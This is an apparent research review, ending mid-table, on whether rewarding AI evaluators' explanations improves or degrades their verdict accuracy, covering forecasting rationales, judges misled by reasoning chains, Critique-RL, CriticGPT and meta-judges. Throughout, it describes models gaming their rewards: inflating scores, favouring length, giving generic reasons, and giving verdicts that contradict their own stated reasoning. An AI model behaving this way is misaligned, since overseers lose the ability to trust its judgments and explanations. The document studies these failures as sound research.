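Forecasting tournaments directly test whether good reasoning goes with accuracy, because forecasters explain their probabilities and events later show how accurate they were. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed 55,463 rationales from a geopolitical tournament held from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty markers of good or bad reasoning, such as the use of statistics from past cases, confirmation bias and extreme confidence. A regression combined the markers into a quality score, using the weights that best predicted accuracy on other rationales.

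The researchers measured accuracy by taking the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and comparing it with the same figure for the median of recent forecasts. This comparison stops hard questions from counting against the people who attempted them. The correlation between quality and accuracy was +0.19 for single forecasts and +0.51 for forecasters' results over a season. With older methods, which mostly count types of words, the correlations were +0.06 and +0.39.

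A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. Luck lowers the correlation, because a sensible forecast of 10% looks bad the one time in ten that the event happens. Averaging over many forecasts removes much of the luck, which helps explain the higher correlation for forecasters. But that higher correlation comes from comparing people, and a careful person may write better and forecast better without either causing the other. An evaluator in training is more like one person writing several judgments of the same question. The correlation for single forecasts is therefore the closer guide, though it also comes from comparing different people.

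Reasoning quality was related to accuracy mainly among the worst rationales, and much less among the better ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by quality score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

The researchers also tried using the score to select forecasts. They took the first thirty on each question, kept the ten or twenty with the highest-scoring rationales, and combined those into one forecast. This selection is a mild version of what training does. It did little to improve accuracy, especially when they combined forecasts by taking the median, which already limits the influence of outliers.

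Other forecasters in the same tournament rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness, but their ratings predicted accuracy less well than the markers did. On those rationales, the ratings correlated with accuracy at only +0.07, compared with +0.23 for the markers. The ratings largely followed length, correlating at +0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relationship with accuracy (−0.03). Extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of a poor forecast once the other markers were taken into account, yet it had almost no effect on the ratings.

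This comparison favours the markers in two ways. First, GPT-4o was given both the forecast and the rationale, while the human raters were given only the rationale, and the marker with the largest positive weight was whether the forecast and rationale agreed. Second, the regression weights were fitted to predict accuracy, while the raters gave a general impression. In a second forecasting study, with 42,809 rationales, human ratings of helpfulness did slightly better than the markers (+0.19 against +0.16). This study also addresses the concern that GPT-4o might have used memorised outcomes of the 2011 to 2015 events in the first study, because the new questions resolved in the summer of 2025, well after its training data ended.

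### Judges that read another model's reasoning

AI judges can become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they also see the reasoning behind the answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers to short factual questions, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning that led to it. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 23% were right. The table gives each judge's results without and with the reasoning. The accuracy figures come from the study, and the other columns are calculated from its error counts.

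| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 58% → 33% | 67% → 55% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 74% → 74% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 63% → 76% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 76% → 84% | 81% → 74% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges can sometimes use it to find errors. The results for Qwen3-8B clearly support the first claim, since it accepted nearly every answer once it saw the reasoning. The second claim is less clear. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter, which raises overall accuracy when three quarters of the answers are wrong. But DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy rose by only about three points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by about seven because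 it rejected so many right answers.

When most of the answers were right, the effect was the reverse. On a set of school mathematics problems where 94% of the answers were right, seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but with the reasoning shown, it accepted 99% of answers. On a harder set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 57.9%. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same set fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, while Llama 3 8B's rose from 52.9% to 63.6%.

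Reasoning from a stronger writer misled even the strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers to the factual questions, GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 87% with it, and GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 88.0% to 51.6%. The share of wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted rose from 12% to 63%. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it leads to a wrong answer.

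They also tested what the judges were responding to by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, including that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. The answers stayed the same, so the insertion should not have affected whether a judge accepted them. With the statements at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers were right. Putting the statements at the end had less effect on GPT-4o, which accepted 39.2%. Making some of the statements false usually lowered acceptance further, but acceptance did not fall steadily as the number of false statements rose.

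The judges in these experiments replied with a single word and wrote no reasoning. The gains from thinking on RewardBench suggest that a judge might be harder to mislead if it checked the answer itself before deciding. A meta-judge may likewise reward a rationale because it reads smoothly.

### What the correlations mean for training

The covariance between apparent quality and correctness is positive in these studies, but often small. The forecasting correlations are all above zero. For the factual questions, we can treat acceptance as a quality score of 1 and rejection as 0. When Qwen3-8B judges answers from the same model, the covariance is +0.062 without the reasoning and +0.018 with it. When GPT-4o judges DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, the figures are +0.191 and +0.023. In both cases, seeing the reasoning made the score much less informative, but the covariance stayed positive.

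If the same held for an evaluator's own rationales, rewarding their quality would make verdicts more accurate at first. That is a reasonable guess, but these studies can't confirm it, because the factual-question figures pool different questions, which can hide a negative covariance within each one, and the forecasts come from thousands of different people. A direct test would collect several judgments of each question from one evaluator and check whether the rationales for the correct judgments score higher.

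Even a positive result in that test might not last once training began. The hypothetical evaluator in the previous section started with a correlation of +0.31, stronger than the +0.19 for single forecasts, and still lost 15 points of accuracy under heavy optimisation. The forecasting results are a reason for concern because the score was most informative about the worst rationales, which training would soon make rare. After that, the reward would mostly depend on differences between decent and excellent rationales, where a higher score is a poor guide to accuracy.

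The markers may also be a weaker sign of accuracy when a model is rewarded for producing them. The forecasters competed on accuracy and were not rewarded for the markers, which did not yet exist. A forecaster who cited the record of past cases had probably looked it up, which may have improved the forecast. A model rewarded for citing past cases can learn to cite them without comparing them to the case at hand. Length is even easier to produce, and an evaluator trained on ratings like those in the tournament could raise its score by writing more without changing its verdicts.

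The grader's reliability can also change, because it depends on which model wrote the text. When GPT-4o could see the reasoning, it accepted 29% of wrong answers from Qwen3-8B and 87% of those from DeepSeek-V3.1. If an evaluator writes like Qwen3-8B before training and like DeepSeek-V3.1 after it, a grader that looked reliable in a test before training may accept most of the evaluator's mistakes.

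## Has accuracy fallen in experiments that rewarded the explanation?

Accuracy has fallen in some experiments, mostly by a few points, while other comparisons in the same papers show it holding steady or rising. The fullest evidence comes from Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025). *Critique-RL* trained critics, which are evaluators that judge an answer and also advise its author on how to fix it. The reward depended on whether a second model reached the correct answer after reading the advice. It therefore measured how useful an explanation was to a solver, which may have little to do with how good the explanation looked.

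### Paying a critic for another model's revision

A solver model answers a mathematics question. The critic reads the question and the answer, judges whether the answer is right, and writes advice. The solver then answers again with this critique in its prompt. Xi and colleagues kept the solver's parameters fixed, so only the critic learned. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the critic to imitate example critiques. For their first experiments, they filtered these examples by whether they had led to correct revisions.

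They then tried three rewards, each calculated from whether the solver's two answers were right:

| First answer | Second answer | Revision reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

None of these rewards includes the critic's own verdict. A verdict affects the reward only through what the solver does next.

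The revision and improvement rewards are more similar than they look. If the training algorithm compares several critiques of the same first answer, the improvement reward subtracts the same amount from each critique's score, so the ranking and the gaps between scores are the same as under the revision reward. The correction reward gives five times as much for fixing a wrong answer as for leaving a right answer right.

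On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the revision and improvement rewards both produced conservative critics. The solver changed fewer of its right answers to wrong ones but didn't fix many more of its wrong answers. The correction reward produced an aggressive critic, whose advice led the solver to fix more wrong answers but also made it more likely to change right ones to wrong ones. Under each reward, the critic became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues suggest that this happened because all three rewards are based on the critic's helpfulness and not on its judgment.

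Such a reward can bias verdicts even if the critic knows as much as before. Suppose the solver always keeps an answer that the critic approves. When the critic objects, the solver still ends up right on 70% of the answers that were initially right, and it fixes 20% of the wrong ones. Let p be the critic's probability that the first answer is right. Under the revision reward, the expected reward is p for approving and 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) for objecting, so approving yields more whenever p is above 0.4. Under the correction reward, the expected reward is 0.2p for approving and 0.14p + 0.2(1 − p) for objecting, so approving yields more only when p is above about 0.77.

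To maximize accuracy, a critic would switch from rejecting to approving when an answer's probability of being right passes 0.5. With these invented numbers, the revision reward encourages the critic to approve some answers that are probably wrong, and the correction reward encourages it to reject many that are probably right. Under either reward, the switching point depends on how often the solver fixes wrong answers and how often it makes right ones wrong, so the same critic could learn different biases with different solvers.

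### Verdict accuracy under indirect rewards

In their main tests, Xi and colleagues compared the imitation-only critic with versions of two earlier methods. In the original *Retroformer* (2023), a small model writes reflections that help a larger, frozen model improve its next attempt. The other, CTRL, comes from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained critics to help a model revise its programs. In that study, going from one round of criticism to three raised the share of programming problems solved from 11.76% to 15.15%.

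Both methods, as adapted for mathematics, reward the critic according to the solver's results, but they use different reinforcement-learning algorithms. The table gives the critics' verdict accuracy on three datasets, for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The last column gives results for Xi and colleagues' proposed remedy, which also rewards verdicts.

| Dataset and model | Imitation only | Retroformer | CTRL | Critique-RL |
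| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, 3B | 66.5% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 76.3% | 77.6% | 76.7% | 87.4% |
| AQuA, 3B | 62.0% | 58.4% | 62.2% | 69.9% |
| MATH, 7B | 67.6% | 68.0% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K, 7B | 79.4% | 77.1% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| AQuA, 7B | 68.7% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 78.1% |

Retroformer training lowered verdict accuracy in three of the six comparisons, and CTRL training lowered it in none. On average, Retroformer's verdicts were 0.6 points less accurate than the imitation-only critic's, and CTRL's were 2.4 points more accurate. The critiques became more useful under both methods, since the solver's revised answers improved in all six comparisons.

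The clearest divergence between answer accuracy and verdict accuracy is in the 3B model's results on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Retroformer training raised the accuracy of the revised answers from 46.5% to 51.2%, while verdict accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.4%. AQuA's test set has only 254 questions, so the fall amounts to about nine verdicts and could easily be due to chance. The paper gives no error bars. It also reports the best results from training, which could hide a later decline.

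The indirect rewards did less well in five further comparisons, which used other models. Verdict accuracy was below the imitation-only level in three of the five for Retroformer and in four for CTRL. With Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, Retroformer training raised revised accuracy from 50.8% to 52.1% but lowered verdict accuracy from 68.1% to 63.9%. That is about 56 fewer correct verdicts on 1,319 questions, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance than the AQuA result.

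Four of the five used stronger solvers, and their critics may have been approving almost every answer. One solver, a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, got 84.6% of its first answers right on a set of 500 MATH problems and 21.6% right on TheoremQA, a harder set that the critics hadn't trained on. A critic that approved every answer would have the same verdict accuracy. CTRL training moved the critic's accuracy from 83.4% to 84.8% on the first set and from 24.4% to 21.3% on the second. If training made the critic approve more answers, that would explain both changes. The remedy reached 51.1% on TheoremQA, more than double the other critics' scores, but a critic that rejected every answer would have scored 78.4%. Separate accuracy figures for right and wrong answers would show what happened, but the paper plots those only for its first experiments on GSM8K.

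### Keeping the verdict in the reward

The remedy has two stages. The first uses a verdict-only reward. In the second, the critic earns the revision reward plus a smaller reward for a correct verdict, minus a penalty for drifting from the version that the first stage produced. (The paper gives the weight on the verdict reward as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix.)

Xi and colleagues also ran the second stage without its two verdict terms, meaning the verdict reward and the drift penalty. These are the results for the 3B model:

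| Training | MATH verdicts | MATH revised answers | AQuA verdicts | AQuA revised answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 78.7% | 45.9% | 68.2% | 54.7% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% | 69.9% | 56.7% |
| Both stages, no verdict terms in the second | 77.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% | 53.5% |

When training left out the two verdict terms, verdict accuracy on AQuA ended 6.6 points below its level after the first stage. That fall is larger than any in the Retroformer comparisons, but it amounts to only about 17 questions. The revised answers also got worse, so the training made the critic worse at both jobs. The trade-off is clearer on MATH, where revised answers improved by 1.4 points and verdict accuracy fell by 1.0. The experiment removed both terms at once, so we can't tell which one had been maintaining verdict accuracy.

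Once the reward included the verdict terms, the choice of helpfulness reward mattered much less. Replacing the revision reward with the improvement or correction reward left verdict accuracy at 82% or above on MATH and 68.4% on AQuA. Skipping the first stage and rewarding both correct verdicts and helpfulness from the start gave 79.7% and 66.5%, well above the imitation-only critic. Rewarding useful explanations is therefore compatible with much better verdicts, at least when the developer has gold labels and also rewards correct verdicts.

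Better judgment may also have improved the advice. In one test, an answer checker identified the wrong first answers, so the critics only had to give advice. The critics trained with the remedy still helped the solver most. However, a critique can help the solver even when its verdict is wrong. GPT-4o used reference solutions to grade 600 of these critics' successes, in which a critique had led the solver from a wrong answer to a right one. It found that 96.2% of the critiques contained a correct verdict. The other 3.8% contained a faulty verdict, but a reward based only on the revision would have given them full credit.

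### Critics of web pages

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to websites in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*. They trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write, criticise and revise a page. As critic, the model reads the page's code without running it, judges whether the page meets each stated requirement, and proposes a fix for each one it doesn't meet. A browser then tests the page, and the results serve as gold labels for the critic's verdicts.

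The verdict reward was balanced accuracy, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect set of verdicts earns 1. The helpfulness reward was the average test score of three revisions minus the score of the draft. The researchers compared four ways of using the two rewards, and tested the resulting pages on two benchmarks:

| Critic's reward | WebRise, first page | WebRise, revised page | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, revised page |
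| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Rewarding critics only for helpfulness led to worse final pages on WebRise, and slightly better ones on WebGen-Bench, than rewarding them only for verdicts. The scores are for the pages, and the paper doesn't report the critics' verdict accuracy for each of these runs, so the ablation can't show that the helpfulness reward made verdicts less accurate.

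It also cannot show that the critic was less useful. The critic shares its parameters with the model that writes the pages, so its reward also affects the first drafts. On WebRise, the helpfulness-only model was 2.6 points behind before any criticism and 2.5 points behind afterwards, so revision added about as much under either reward. On WebGen-Bench, revision added 11.9 points under the helpfulness reward and 6.6 under the verdict reward. Some of that difference may be because weaker drafts leave more to fix.

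Two of the paper's examples show what each reward misses. In one, the critic reported that selecting messages on a chat-sharing page was broken because a hidden checkbox was out of sync with the display, but selection already worked. The revision synchronised the checkbox and the feature still passed its tests, so a helpfulness reward could not detect the false alarm. In the other, two critiques of a petition page gave identical verdicts and earned the same verdict reward, 0.75, but only one found the mistake that disabled signing, and only the revision based on that critique fixed the page.

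Meng and colleagues also adapted Critique-RL to this task, with a frozen solver. The revised pages scored 33.8 on WebRise and 28.5 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 32.8 and 31.1 for an untrained model that criticised and revised its own pages. Critique-RL worked on mathematics questions, but it evidently needs further work to transfer to web pages.

### Rewarding the text of the explanation

In the experiments described so far, the reward for an explanation depended on a solver's later success. Wang and colleagues tried a reward closer to the concern about better-looking reasoning, calculated from the evaluator's reasons without considering its verdict. Like their rationale score, the reward rises with the share of an expert's reasons that the evaluator recovers, but it also rises when the matching reasons come near the top of the evaluator's list. If an expert gave four reasons and the evaluator's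 first and third reasons match two of them, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or about 0.42.

When Wang and colleagues trained with this reward alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. This is the theory's first mechanism, in which nothing ties the verdict to the text, occurring in an actual evaluator. The researchers responded by adopting the gated reward. They mention the run only in a short note, without figures, so readers can't tell how often the contradictions occurred or how much they lowered accuracy. If an evaluator's reasons favoured the right answer 85% of the time, and a random 10% of its verdicts contradicted its reasons, its accuracy would be 78%. If only 1% did, the loss would be less than a point. DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics system whose training also penalised invented flaws in its critiques, is a counterexample to the claim that rewarding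 critiques must necessarily reduce accuracy.

SuperCorrect, a baseline in Xi and colleagues' paper, also rewards the text, but more crudely. It trains a model to prefer critiques written by a stronger teacher, here DeepSeek-R1, to those written by a student model. On GSM8K, its revised accuracy was 72.8%, against 69.1% for the imitation-only critic, but its verdict accuracy was 62.2%, against 76.3%. That 14-point gap is much larger than any that the indirect rewards produced. Xi and colleagues think the method may have damaged judgment because the problems were easy enough that the student's output was often no worse than the teacher's. Training would then have penalised some good judgments because the student wrote them. However, SuperCorrect also used different training data and a different procedure, so we can't tell whether the preference for the teacher's critiques caused the gap.

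*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used a meta-judge to grade judgments without gold labels. One model, Llama 3 8B, wrote answers, scored them out of five with a short justification, and then, as meta-judge, compared pairs of its own judgments of the same answer. These comparisons supplied the training data. The meta-judge saw both the score and the justification, so the training rewarded the verdict and rationale together.

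The table shows how often the model's rankings agreed with human rankings after each round of training. The comparison model went through the same training on its own scores but was never trained as a judge.

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with a meta-judge | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| No judge training | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

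Agreement with human rankings fell by 5.5 points in the first round, rose to 3.4 points above its starting level in the second, and then lost the gain. Only the first two rounds trained the model on judgments. The last two trained it on answers alone, and the comparison model's agreement also fell in the third round, so the later decline is weak evidence that the model over-optimised for the meta-judge's preferences. The researchers suspect a distribution shift, because the model's own answers had become less like the human-written answers in the test. Agreement with GPT-4 on answers from the original Llama model supports that explanation, since it rose from 51.5% before training to 57.4% at the end with no comparable fall. Both tests were small, with 190 prompts for the human rankings and 170 pairs of answers for GPT-4's.

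The meta-judge itself got worse. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time a round later. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five, which left less room to separate good answers from excellent ones. The meta-judge also favoured longer judgments, so the researchers discarded training pairs whose winner was too long. The earlier calculation used a fixed quality score, but here the grader changes along with the evaluator it grades.

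### Bugs found and bugs invented

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI study behind CriticGPT, human raters supplied the reward. CriticGPT reads a question and a program and comments on particular lines. It gives no overall verdict, but each comment amounts to a verdict that something is wrong, so it can fail by missing a real bug or by inventing one.

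Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and recorded what they had done. They then rated several critiques of each program, favouring, as instructed, those that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks. A reward model learned to predict their overall rankings. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could check whether a critique had found it, so this reward is much better grounded than a general impression of quality.

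Training on it made the critic miss fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching this improvement with a larger model would have taken about 30 times as much pre-training computation. The critic also invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives this as part of the reason trainers preferred it on naturally occurring bugs. In this case, the explanations' accuracy and people's liking for them mostly increased together.

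There was still a trade-off, because critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. Models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. On naturally occurring bugs, the critic trained with reinforcement learning alone could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The researchers think it had become more conservative, making fewer false claims but missing more problems. But this apparent loss depended on the baseline, since they also note that ChatGPT had received more training. The critic missed fewer problems and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

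The researchers could also choose a point on the trade-off after training. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and picked the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

A larger modifier favours longer critiques, which quote and comment on more possible problems. These critiques find more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between the two is best for training other models. A reward for thoroughness would push a critic towards longer critiques even if its developer wanted a different balance.

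The known bugs seem to have mattered. In tests that used GPT-4 in place of human raters, critics trained only on ratings of unmodified programs did much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs. Contractors agreed less when they had no known bug to check against, and the researchers suspect that this made the reward model worse. The result suggests caution about rewarding rationales on tasks where graders have nothing to check against, though the two groups of critics also trained on different programs.

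### Learning to write reasons

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators trained to explain their verdicts were clearly less accurate, but the training didn't reward the explanations. The models learned to predict which of two stories from a Reddit writing forum had received more upvotes. Evaluators that output only a verdict, "A" or "B", reached 78% accuracy. Those trained to write reasons first reached 72%, or 74% according to the paper's passage on model size. The test set has 2,480 pairs, so a difference of four to six points is unlikely to be chance.

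The evaluators learned their reasons by imitating GPT-4.1, which picked the more popular story only 70.2% of the time without special training. Imitating its reasons may have made their judgments more like its own, so we can't separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of copying a weaker judge. Fein and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning adds noise to judgments of literary quality.

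They also looked for features of explanations that went with correct verdicts in judges that hadn't trained on the stories. Verdicts were 14.8% more likely to be correct when the explanation discussed the plot, but most other features had almost no relation to accuracy. Rewarding those other features would have had little effect on accuracy at first.

### The experiments compared

| Study | What training rewarded | What happened to verdicts | Main confound |
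| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xi and colleagues, Retroformer and CTRL | The solver's success after reading the critique | In the main tests, accuracy fell in three of six comparisons for Retroformer and none for CTRL | Small differences, no error bars, and best results reported |
| Xi and colleagues, second stage without verdict terms | The solver's revised answer | Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on AQuA and 1.0 on MATH | The run also dropped the penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic |
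| Xi and colleagues, SuperCorrect | Preference for a stronger model's critiques | Accuracy was 14 points below the imitation-only critic's | Different training data and procedure |
| Meng and colleagues, helpfulness only | Improvement in the revised page | Not reported; page scores were lower on one benchmark and higher on the other | The critic shares parameters with the page writer |
| Wang and colleagues, rationale only | Match with an expert's reasons | Verdicts stopped matching the model's own reasoning | No figures |
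| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | A meta-judge's preference between whole judgments | Agreement with humans fell, rose above its starting level, then returned to it | Judge training stopped after round two, and the model's answers changed |
| McAleese and colleagues | Human ratings of critiques, mostly with a known bug | The critic missed fewer inserted bugs; on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT | ChatGPT had more training, and a closer comparison removed the loss |
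| Fein and colleagues | Nothing; the evaluators imitated written reasons | Accuracy was 72–74%, against 78% for verdicts alone | The reasons came from a less accurate judge |

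## What happens to the explanation when only the verdict is rewarded?

The explanation often gets worse, even when the verdicts stay as accurate or improve. Two research groups showed this by training copies of the same model on the same data with different rewards. Some of their models gave much worse reasons after verdict-only training, though one model's reasons barely changed. Both groups scored an evaluator's reasons by comparing them with reference reasons, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on how good the references were.

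### Agreement with an expert's reasons

Wang and colleagues built their measure from HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs for which expert annotators recorded and explained their preferences. They used 1,000 pairs, divided equally among general conversation, code, science and engineering, and questions in several languages. GPT-5 turned the annotators' comments on each pair into a list of separate points, dropping vague remarks and merging duplicates. The researchers kept only pairs with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

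The evaluator under test lists five reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. A second model compares the two lists and scores each expert point from 0 to 1, according to how fully one of the evaluator's reasons makes the same point. Each reason can earn credit for only one expert point, so a single broad complaint can't count several times. For one pair,

agreement = total score of the best matching ÷ number of expert points

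and the reported figure is the average over all pairs.

In the advertising example, o3 missed only the expert's complaint about hashtags, so it scored 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. o3-mini credited answer B with a heading that read "Under 100 Characters" but didn't check the length of any advertisement, and it scored 0 ÷ 4.

The example is fairly typical of the two models. Over the whole benchmark, their verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's agreement with the experts was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested reached an agreement score of only about 0.4, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often one expert would recover another's points. The scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of a Qwen model.

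### Same data, different rewards

Wang and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3. They trained one version of each with a verdict-only reward and another with the gated reward, which gives credit for matching the expert's reasons only when the verdict is right. The table shows the effect on the models' reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Gated reward |
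| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with experts, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Agreement with experts, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Reasons that concern only style | 3.8% | 26.2% | 3.0% |
| Reasons that nobody could check against the answers | 2.3% | 21.2% | 0.2% or less |

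Before training, nearly all the reasons pointed to something specific, such as the location of an error. After verdict-only training, fewer than half did. About a third named a standard without saying where the answer fell short of it ("the code has a logical error"), and about a fifth were generic remarks such as "Response B is more detailed".

During training, the share of correct verdicts rose almost identically under the two rewards, so on this data a model could learn to pick the preferred answer without keeping its reasons specific. The gated models did better on RM-Bench, which tests whether evaluators notice subtle errors and resist being swayed by style, and on JudgeBench, which has harder questions that need knowledge or careful reasoning.

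| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict-only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gated | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict-only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | Gated | 87.1% | 82.0% |

One reading is that evaluators cope better with unfamiliar questions when they rely on specific evidence, because shortcuts that work on one dataset may fail on another. But the advantage was uneven. For the larger model, the gated reward raised its code score on JudgeBench from 76.2% to 95.2% but did not change its mathematics score.

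The large rise in agreement on HelpSteer3 should also be discounted somewhat, because the gated model had trained on HelpSteer3 comments that the researchers had split into points the same way as those in the test set. On the creative-writing pairs, which came from a different field and different annotators, the gated model finished only 0.014 above its starting point, and the reward mainly prevented the decline that verdict-only training caused.

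The published version of Wang and colleagues' paper also reports that 7.8% of verdicts from the model rewarded only for its reasons contradicted those reasons. The February version did not include this figure.

### How much of the decline is wording?

Some of the fall in agreement may reflect how the evaluator phrases its reasons rather than what it notices. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only the points that identify a problem, so the experts' lists contain only criticisms. In one example, an expert objected that answer B lacked a "Unique Abilities" section. Before training, the model wrote that A had this section and B did not, which counted as a match. After verdict-only training, it wrote that A included all the required sections and named this one, which did not count, although it is close to the same observation. One-sided praise more than tripled under verdict-only training, so this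 kind of mismatch could have become much more common.

The matching can also be loose. In another example, an expert complained that an answer turned off all of a program's automatic imports when the user wanted to stop only one kind. The gated model was credited with this point for writing that the answer didn't mention that users might have to adjust imports by hand, which is a different complaint.

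Wording is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The share of reasons that cite specific evidence fell by half, and that measure doesn't depend on the experts' lists. "Response B is more detailed" is also less informative than a quoted error, whichever list it is graded against.

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model has goals of its own and behaves well during training to protect them. These experiments did not test for hidden goals, and the results can be explained without them. The reward depended only on the verdict, so training put no pressure on the model to keep its explanations specific.

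### Why right verdicts can have wrong reasons

A verdict between two answers is easy to guess. If an evaluator can see the real difference in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses. A verdict-only reward gives those guesses the same credit as its other right verdicts.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* and compare evaluation with mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely. The models they tested rarely reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid working. But on HelpSteer3, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a specialised evaluator with 7 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference,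 because the mathematical working only had to be valid, while the critiques had to overlap with what human annotators had written, which a valid critique can fail to do.

The same researchers trained one evaluator with a verdict-only reward and another that also earned a bonus for matching human critiques. The verdict-only model used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, and the other model used 4,436. The verdict-only model used words like "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often, while the other more often wrote "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated". These differences fit the rise in generic praise that Wang and colleagues' training produced. But the paper compares only the two trained models, so the vocabularies may differ because the bonus widened one rather than because the verdict-only reward narrowed the other.

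The bonus also improved accuracy, though by less than the paper reports. The paper gives average scores across seven benchmarks of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. But the seven individual scores for the model with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is about two points instead of three.

### Measuring spurious correctness

The other controlled comparison comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*. They measured spurious correctness by having Gemini 3 Pro act as meta-judge. It read a reference explanation, picked out the factors that decided the matter, and checked whether the evaluator's rationale explicitly identified them. If the reference mentioned a calculation error and the evaluator complained about tone, the rationale failed. Vague rationales failed too. Two figures follow from these checks:

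spurious correctness = right verdicts with failed rationales ÷ all right verdicts

joint score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

The joint score is the share of all pairs on which the evaluator was right and gave an acceptable rationale.

Lai and colleagues trained two versions each of Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. One version was rewarded based only on its verdict. The other was trained with their method, R-Align, which gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and a meta-judge accepts the rationale. All figures in the table are percentages.

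| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy, verdict-only | Accuracy, R-Align | Spurious before | Spurious, verdict-only | Spurious, R-Align |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
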